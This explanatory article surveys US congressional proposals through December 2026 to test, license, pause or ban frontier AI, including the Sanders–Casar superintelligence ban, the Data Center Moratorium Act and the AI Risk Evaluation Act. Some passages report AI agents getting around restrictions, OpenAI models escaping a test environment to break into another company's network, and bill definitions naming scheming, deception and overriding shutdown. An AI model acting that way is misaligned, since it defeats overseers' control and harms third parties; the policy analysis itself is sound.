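# US proposals for federal monitoring or a temporary slowdown of advanced AI development

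## Federal AI oversight today and the proposals to change it

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have proposed laws to test or audit frontier models, or to slow or halt their development. Frontier models are general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a few companies can afford to make them. Congress has passed none of these proposals, and as of early December 2026 no federal statute specifically regulated frontier models.

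Most of the bills address catastrophic risk, the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large damage, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. Each bill sets its own threshold for catastrophe. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Some sponsors worry more about superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks, and about models that do the research for their own successors faster than people can supervise it.

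### How a frontier model is made

To develop an advanced AI model, a company first buys or rents many thousands of specialized chips and runs them together in data centers. During training, which can take months, the chips adjust the model's weights (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what it does) until the model predicts vast amounts of text and other data well. The total number of arithmetic operations is called the training compute, and several laws define which models they cover by this measure. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, work with software tools and refuse certain requests.

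Next, the company's staff, and sometimes outsiders, test whether the model can do things like give real help to someone making a pathogen or break into a secured network. Around the same time, the company usually starts to use the model itself. This internal use matters because one of the main uses of a strong new model is research on the next one. The company releases the model to customers last. It can offer the model as a service on its own computers, which lets it withdraw the model later, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which can't be undone. In practice the stages overlap, since staff also test and use half-trained versions.

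A government could step in at any of these points, and much of what a law can achieve depends on which one lawmakers choose. They could restrict the building of data centers before training begins, or limit the size of a training run. A check before release is the most familiar idea, since regulators already do something like it with drugs and aircraft, but it misses the period when only the company uses the model. For that reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other advocacy groups asked the Senate's leaders in a September letter for examination of models before internal as well as external deployment. After release, the government can still use incident reports, fines and shutdown orders, though shutdown orders do little about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

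### What is binding and what is voluntary

No federal law requires a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, tell the government the results, or get permission before release. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs and safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. As of August 3, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of well over a hundred AI bills, showed one as enacted: the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers sexually exploitative images published without the subject's consent. Congress has also put AI provisions in the annual defense act, but those in the 2026 act concern military and intelligence use, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. General laws, including export controls on advanced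 chips and product liability, still apply to AI companies.

Voluntary arrangements have filled part of the gap. A White House executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which certain developers can share models with the government before public release for national security and cybersecurity assessment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* called it a continuation of self-regulation. The first deadlines, set on December 3, call for the companies to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors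 to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord remains nonbinding, as a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes.

It is less clear how voluntary this arrangement is in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If so, companies are under considerable pressure to cooperate. But a company that refused would break no law, and this president or the next could drop the arrangement without asking Congress.

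The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, does most of the government's testing. The department founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and renamed it in 2025. CAISI develops methods for measuring what models can do and, under agreements with the companies, tests models for abilities that bear on national security, such as hacking. It cannot require a company to hand over a model or block a model's release. It also lacks a firm legal basis of its own. Steptoe listed bills in both chambers that would write such a center into law, but neither had got past introduction by August. Several of the proposals would give CAISI, or a new regulator beside it in the Commerce Department, the power to issue orders that companies have to obey.

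The states have gone further. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to issue a transparency report with each new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, and SB 315 adds an independent third-party audit. As of June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum compared the three, the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 but the governor had not yet signed it. Whether federal law should displace (or "preempt") such state laws is one of the most contested questions in the debate.

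### How a proposal becomes law

A bill formally exists once a senator or representative introduces it. It receives a number, prefixed S. in the Senate or H.R. in the House of Representatives, and goes to the committees responsible for its subject. Most bills never leave committee. If a committee approves one, the full chamber can take it up for a vote, though the Senate's rules add further obstacles. The other chamber must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it. If the president vetoes it, it becomes law only if two thirds of each chamber vote to override.

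A bill that passes one chamber may still not become law. In January 2026, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, but in August Steptoe still listed it as passed only by the Senate. Bills also lapse if Congress has not passed them by the end of its two-year term, and the current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. Unless Congress acts within weeks, sponsors will have to reintroduce every pending bill named here in the 120th. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) notes that Democrats will hold the majority in both chambers of that Congress.

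News reports often use the word "bill" for proposals that have not been introduced. Sometimes members have only announced that legislation is coming, perhaps with an outline. In a discussion draft, members publish legal text for comment but have not introduced it, so no committee has it and no chamber can vote on it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft by June 4, 2026, when Roll Call published *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 they introduced its provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The Future of Privacy Forum observed that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The July bill does require it, so harms from separate events can no longer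 be combined to meet the definition.

Other proposals stall before they reach a committee. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Days later, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators wanted, among other things, a duty of care for AI companies. Nearly three months later, Hashim and colleagues reviewed the serious frontier AI bills then under consideration and found no such bill among them.

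### The proposals since 2023

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, released the first proposal of this kind to attract wide notice. Their framework, a statement of principles without legal text, called for an independent body to license the developers of advanced models. In December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced a related bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created a Commerce Department office to review the most powerful models before release. The bill lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended.

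Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would create a Department of Energy program to evaluate advanced systems and gather data on dangers such as loss of human control, and it would require developers to take part. Licensing and mandatory federal testing had both already been proposed by 2025 with support from both parties, but neither came close to a floor vote.

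The number of proposals grew in 2026, as did the amount of finished legal text behind them. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes certain protections, including federal review of AI products before release. The FRONTIER Act followed in July with three sponsors from each party, according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That same month, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, eventually signed by more than 1,300 of them, asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The office of Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat, presents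 the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own.

By September, the coalition behind the letter to the Senate could cite a summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents, as well as several whistleblowers. On September 23, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that their legislation would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. In October, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a plan with six principles for a federal framework, but no accompanying bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure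 Frontier AI*, 2026).

The three most recent proposals are the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Trahan has released the revised FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE and MONITOR proposals the strongest to date, and they note that only the SAFE draft has a Republican backer, and just one. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced some of them.

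The table sorts the main proposals by position and gives their status in early December 2026. For bills introduced before August, the status is based on Steptoe's August list. The sorting is a little rough, and the SAFE draft appears twice because it combines government testing with a power to limit how fast models improve. Outside Congress, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a prominent advocate of the pacing position. According to Newsweek, he wants democracies to slow frontier AI development through regulation while export controls hold China back.

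| Position | Main bill or plan | Stage at which it acts | Sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Before training, at the building of data centers | Sen. Sanders (I-VT), Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) | Introduced |
| | Ban on superintelligence | Development | Sen. Sanders, Rep. Casar (D-TX) | Made public September 23, 2026 |
| Government testing | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Testing, before release | Sens. Hawley (R-MO), Blumenthal (D-CT) | Introduced September 2025 |
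| | SAFE AI Act | Testing, before internal use and before release | Reps. Beyer (D-VA), Jacobs (D-CA), Maloy (R-UT) | Discussion draft |
| Licensed auditors and stop orders | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Development, internal use and release | Reps. Obernolte (R-CA), Trahan (D-MA) and four others; Trahan leads the revised version | Introduced July 23, 2026; revised since |
| | MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Sen. Schiff (D-CA) | Introduced December 3, 2026 |
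| Pacing | SAFE AI Act, limits on the growth of capabilities | Training and internal use | As above | Discussion draft |
| | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Internal use for AI research (monitoring only) | Rep. Whitesides (D-CA) and co-leads | Outline of provisions public |
| No new mandates | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Internal controls and outside audits, by agreement | Trump administration and six companies | In effect, nonbinding |
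| | SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) | Use of AI products, through relief from existing rules | Sen. Cruz (R-TX) | Introduced |

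## The case for a pause until safety rules exist

Members of Congress who want a pause argue, roughly, that the companies building frontier models admit they may lose control of them, and that no binding rule would make a company stop if it lost control. They also argue that competition keeps any company from stopping alone, so Congress should halt all of them together until a regulator has written safety rules.

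### The steps of the argument

The sponsors base their claim about losing control largely on the companies' own words. When Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced their proposed superintelligence ban on September 3, 2026, they quoted the developers' safety policies. Meta had said it would "stop development" of technology it could no longer operate safely, and OpenAI that it would "halt further development". Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. Sanders and Casar accuse all three companies of taking no meaningful steps to back up these promises in the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders). They also cite a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got around their restrictions.

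The policies show that the companies take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it, but not that any company has reached the point at which it promised to stop. Each company set its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has crossed it, which is a large part of what the sponsors object to. In the same announcement, Casar said that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." His comparison leaves out the state laws, though those mostly require plans and reports.

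Competition discourages any one company from stopping alone, a familiar problem in economics. The company would lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that carry on, and someone would build the dangerous model anyway. Its managers can keep going even if they sincerely wish that everyone would stop. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, collects several statements by industry leaders that fit this pattern. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

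Both men made their support depend on other countries, but Congress can only remove the competition at home. Under the sponsors' bill, the new AI department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported Casar's acknowledgment that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. He replied that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair reply to people who favor self-regulation, but it doesn't address what happens if China carries on. An international agreement didn't look close, either. That same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly again that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

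Someone could grant all of this and still prefer testing or licensing, which would also bind every company but wouldn't stop work while officials wrote the rules. To justify a halt, the sponsors also need the premise that a model built in the meantime could do harm no later rule can undo. Casar points to the speed of progress, with only four years between the first ChatGPT and models that he says nobody can properly control. Some people inside the companies share the worry. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was less sure and thought superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong.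 Both endorsed the bill. They know the technology well, but they are a self-selected few, and their colleagues disagree widely about the odds. A reader who expects the next few models to be manageable has little reason to accept the sponsors' premise.

### Earlier calls for a halt

In March 2023, before the bills were introduced, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't quickly agree to pause.

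No leading lab paused, and no government intervened. Musk himself announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. The letter did help bring the subject to politicians' attention, and within six months Senators Blumenthal and Hawley released their licensing framework, which did not include a pause.

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, a shorter document from the same institute, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, the signers included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement named no particular model and set no fixed duration.

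Companies kept racing to build more capable models after this statement too, but it had more effect on legislation. Sanders quoted it five months later in the findings of his data center bill, and in September 2026 he and Casar proposed a separate bill centered on a prohibition. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would make the prohibition permanent, whereas the statement's signers had named conditions for lifting it.

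### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. It defines separately what the ban and the pause cover.

Stan (2026) reported from the bill's text, in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, that the ban applies to systems that outperform human thinking in most domains or tasks, and to any system that can plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. Three weeks earlier, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had described a wider ban in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It included systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

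The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system short of superintelligence if it displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as any trait that could lead to superintelligence. The six it lists include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to hack into computers by getting around restrictions, to give real help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions.

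The pause would cover systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois measures. Outside estimates put GPT-4 slightly above that level, so the threshold is close to the one in the 2023 letter, though the most advanced systems now far exceed it. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

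From then on, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before offering it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of independent experts. It would also supervise companies as they removed dangerous abilities from their models, such as overriding a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway.

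People who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This matters more in AI than in most industries because developers often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A developer who knowingly risked producing a forbidden trait could be guilty without intending to produce it.

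### Models already on sale

Whether the bill would outlaw current models depends mostly on the precursor clause. The main definition of superintelligence could be disputed for years because, as reported, it doesn't settle which human is the standard or how to count tasks. A model that outperforms the average adult at most desk work may still fall short of the best specialist in each field. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it could qualify as artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that equals human reasoning. Under the "match or exceed" wording of the sponsors' summary, Brockman would have come close to conceding that OpenAI was selling a banned product, though the introduced text gives the company more room.

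The precursor clause gives much less leeway. In the September press release that Reason quotes, the sponsors wrote that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the clause's list, so if the sponsors' description is right, their bill bans current models. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI itself contributed to the research. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as greatly accelerating research, but they would have a harder time disputing "automate", which the list includes without any qualifier.

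This may be what they intend. Casar has said that Congress should immediately ban systems too powerful to control. But the ban is hard to reconcile with the promise of a temporary pause. Almost any frontier model that a company might want to build after the pause would have at least one of the six banned traits, and the ban has no end date. Unless the new department read the list narrowly, chartered companies could resume work only on systems weaker in these respects than the ones they sell today. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The bill would indeed spare small and specialized systems, which have neither the training compute nor the listed traits.

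Because the pause starts at once, a company halfway through a large training run would have to stop. It also couldn't keep a finished model with a listed trait, even unused, since the bill forbids possession as well as internal use. It would have to delete the model or remove the trait. Removal is hard because, for example, a model that can find a software flaw in order to fix it can generally find the same flaw in order to exploit it. Read literally, the ban on possession would also apply to anyone who had downloaded the weights of such a model.

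Some critics who share the sponsors' worries think the ban goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with pushing Congress to act but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, would accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and has wanted a federal AI agency since at least 2023. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban by one country, arguing that it was too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also called the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure what AI systems can do. Marcus was responding to the September 3 announcement. The text that followed dropped the word "match" but kept the ban permanent, so most of his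 objection still applies.

In an interview released on November 11, Casar discussed a narrower measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He said it would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, as Reason notes, so the sponsors of a skinny bill would still have to write a definition, which is the hardest part of the drafting.

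### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, U.S. Senate, March 25, 2026), would freeze the building of new AI data centers and the upgrading of existing ones, but would not restrict training itself. A site of any size counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers. The second test could cover a large scientific supercomputer that never runs a language model, and the bill makes no exception for one.

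The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a long list of conditions. Apart from federal review of AI products before release, these conditions have little to do with AI safety in the narrow sense. The laws would have to prevent job losses from AI and share the companies' wealth with the public. Future data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or take government subsidies. Nearby communities would get the power to reject them, and jobs at the data centers would have to be union jobs. The laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

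An export rule would keep companies from building elsewhere. The Commerce Department would have to block shipments of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws resembling the whole list, so the rule would probably cut off close allies along with China when the bill took effect. The Energy Department could enforce the bill by issuing subpoenas, inspecting sites and withholding future permits, but the bill contains no prison terms.

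A freeze on data center construction would slow frontier training only indirectly. Existing data centers would keep running, and a company could move chips from serving customers to training its next model. Its researchers could also find ways to get more out of the same hardware. The limit would tighten over time as demand grew, but it would not stop a training run already in progress. It would also hurt hospitals, banks and other ordinary users of AI, who compete with the labs for the same capacity. David Krueger, a University of Montreal researcher who wants development to stop, argued in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that voters were objecting to AI itself, and that a pause has to target chips.

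### Slotkin's call

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst from outside the party's progressive wing, joined the calls for a pause in December 2026. In an interview, she called for the first time for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China. Popli (2026) reported the interview on December 7 in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. Slotkin also wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety.

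Slotkin treats AI as a national security issue and compares it to nuclear power. Sanders talks more about oligarchs, though after the midterms he too declared a national emergency over AI, Newsweek reported. Slotkin laid out her plan in a video, and the accompanying post, *Now is the moment for action* (Slotkin, 2026), asked for guardrails "Now. Not in a year or two." A bill would still have to settle a lot, above all which models count as the most advanced and who decides when work may resume. The plan matters to the debate mainly because it combines a halt on models with a halt on data centers, which Sanders has pursued in separate bills.

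### How a pause would end

The 2023 letter proposed the simplest way to end a pause, a time limit, although "at least" six months allowed for a longer one. Such a pause could end before the rules exist. The bills would instead end a pause when certain conditions are met, which could make it last too long.

Under the superintelligence bill, the executive branch would in effect decide when the pause ends. Congress would have to fund the new department, and the Senate would have to confirm its leaders. Officials would then have to write the rules and hire people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for AI companies. The newest cabinet department, Homeland Security, was running within months of its founding law in November 2002, but it took over existing agencies, and an AI department would start with much less. "Fully staffed" is also an odd test because federal agencies almost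 always have vacancies. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by filling them quickly, issuing minimal rules and declaring the conditions met.

The pause would at least give the companies a reason to want rules soon. An industry facing new regulation usually gains from delay, because it can carry on as before until the rules arrive. Under the pause, each month without rules would cost the developers money, so they would press for the department to open quickly, and presumably for lenient rules as well.

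The data center moratorium has no such route, so it would continue if Congress never passed the required laws. Sanders may see this as an advantage, since it would give companies that want to build a reason to support protections for workers and the climate. But Congress deadlocks easily, and the bill ties the freeze to some of the most disputed questions in American politics. However, one Congress can't bind the next, so a later one could repeal the moratorium before the conditions were met, unless a veto stopped it. Congress could also lift the permanent ban on superintelligence, but only by passing another act.

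Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It would let companies build more capable systems once they had shown a competent independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align, control and oversee them. This would give companies a goal to work toward and avoid permanently banning systems that might one day be safe. Much would depend on the authority. If nobody knows how to demonstrate control of a superhuman system, this test is as much a ban as the one Sanders and Casar wrote until someone learns how.

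### Whether development would rebound

A pause could also let progress build up and then arrive all at once. While large training runs are illegal, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. Suppose, for illustration, that the supply of chips doubles every year and that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After a two-year pause, a company would have four times the chips and could get four times as much out of each, so its first new run could be effectively 16 times as large as its last. Without the pause, it would have made two yearly fourfold increases, with a chance to study the model in between. This should trouble people who fear sudden jumps in ability more than steady growth.

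No country has ever paused frontier AI, so the size of the rebound is a guess. Investors might not pay for chips that companies couldn't use for training, particularly if nobody knew when the halt would end. The rebound would also depend on the rules in place afterward. The 2023 letter asked labs to use the six-month pause to develop shared safety protocols, but if they hadn't finished, nothing would have limited the first training run afterward. The Sanders and Casar bill would require a company to have a charter and an approved plan, and the department could insist on smaller steps.

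The scope of the pause matters as much. Companies could keep accumulating hardware if only training were halted, or keep training on existing machines if only construction were halted. Halting both, as Slotkin proposes, would reduce the idle computing power available when the pause ends, as would the chip limits Krueger wants. Neither approach would do much to stop researchers from testing new methods on models below the 10^25 threshold, and each improvement would let them get more from the training runs still allowed.

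## The case for government testing before release

Senators from both parties have proposed letting companies keep building frontier models while federal experts examine each one before its public release. They argue that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own model. They also think only the government knows enough to test properly for some of the worst risks, including nuclear weapons and attacks on critical computer networks.

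### Why companies' own tests may not be enough

The leading companies already test their models and publish long reports on the results. But each company chooses its own tests and how much effort to put into them, often with a rival's launch only weeks away. In September, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether firms "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves rather than maximize their value, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The same month, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

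Outsiders can't easily tell a thorough test from a hurried one, so a reassuring result counts for less when it comes from the company that wants to sell the model. This conflict of interest doesn't make the companies' results wrong, and some of the most alarming findings about frontier models come from their own developers, who could have kept quiet.

The argument from secrecy is strongest for nuclear weapons. A tester can't judge whether a model's advice on bomb design is right without knowing how to design a bomb, and US law treats most of that knowledge as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear warheads. The agency's experts have tested Claude models since 2024, and in 2025 the two organizations announced a filter that identifies dangerous nuclear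 conversations. The National Security Agency likewise knows about software flaws and foreign hacking methods that it hasn't made public, though private firms employ many of the best people in cybersecurity. The government has less of an advantage in biology, because much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers and university labs.

Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four fellow Democrats also see a benefit for the companies. They made this point in an August letter to the administration, which Warner's office published with *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cited a security concern without disclosing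 what it was, and later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on June 30, after 18 days of private negotiations. The senators want a process set out in law, with public standards, partly because they fear that customers will otherwise switch to Chinese models that seem more predictable.

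The administration's voluntary framework offers little of that predictability. The White House finalized it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so a company outside the arrangement can't read the standards its next model might have to meet.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938, U.S. Senate, 2025), covers systems that take more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system, or takes steps to start training one, counts as a developer. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

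The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up an evaluation program. Every developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the program needs. That could include the system's code, training data, weights and detailed information about how the company trained it. Competitors and foreign spies would want the same material, but the bill has no specific rules for storing it. Keeping a copy of the weights in a federal laboratory would also create a second place to steal them from.

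A developer that didn't meet these duties could not release its system, and would face a daily fine if it did. The ban is meant to make companies cooperate and doesn't depend on how the model performs.

The tests would be classified and standardized. They would measure how likely a model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which the model deceives the people who run it. Red teams, testers who play the part of attackers, would have to be as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. The program would also bring in independent assessors where feasible. The developer would then get a formal report on the risks and safety measures.

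Some of these terms would be hard to test for. An adverse incident can also be a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labor markets. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, 2025) listed civil liberties and labor protections beside national security, so the sponsors clearly meant to include such harms. But no laboratory test can measure what a model will do to the job market. The loose definition of loss of control also covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when asked for two would technically qualify. The program's staff would have to separate the serious cases from the trivial ones.

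The bill sets no pass mark. A company whose model did badly could release it the day after receiving its report. The text doesn't specify how long a company must wait, or require the tests to be finished before release. Most companies would probably hesitate to sell a model that federal testers had just found dangerous, if only because of the lawsuits that would follow a disaster. The administration could also step in under other laws, as it did with Anthropic in June. Still, the testing would be classified, so the public might never learn that a model had done badly.

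The release ban also leaves out internal use. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could run thousands of copies of an untested model on its own research. The duty to participate starts earlier, with training, so the department could ask to test an unreleased model, and a company that refused would be breaking the law. But the department couldn't order the company to stop using the model internally. The senators' August letter gives an example of harm before release. In July, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without being told to.

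The sponsors mainly want the program to give Congress information. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send lawmakers a detailed plan, based on the test results, for permanent oversight, and update it at least once a year. The plan would cover standards, certification and licensing, and might recommend a new agency. If the department took the full 90 days it is allowed to set up the program, the first plan would draw on at most nine months of testing.

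The program would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", including "potential nationalization". That is a striking option in a bill with a Republican lead sponsor, but the program could only propose nationalization, and the bill would not authorize it. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### Senator Warner's two bills

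Warner took a different approach in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061, U.S. Senate, 2026), which he introduced on July 21. The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health. The definition doesn't depend on size, so a small model specialized in virology might qualify.

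This definition should stay useful longer than a compute threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. But a company has to know how dangerous its model is before it can know whether the testing law applies. Warner would give part of this problem to a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which would work out how to evaluate which abilities count. Its members would come from agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury and from outside government. Some of the outside members would be experts affiliated with AI developers, and they would have to stay out of votes that directly benefited them or their employers.

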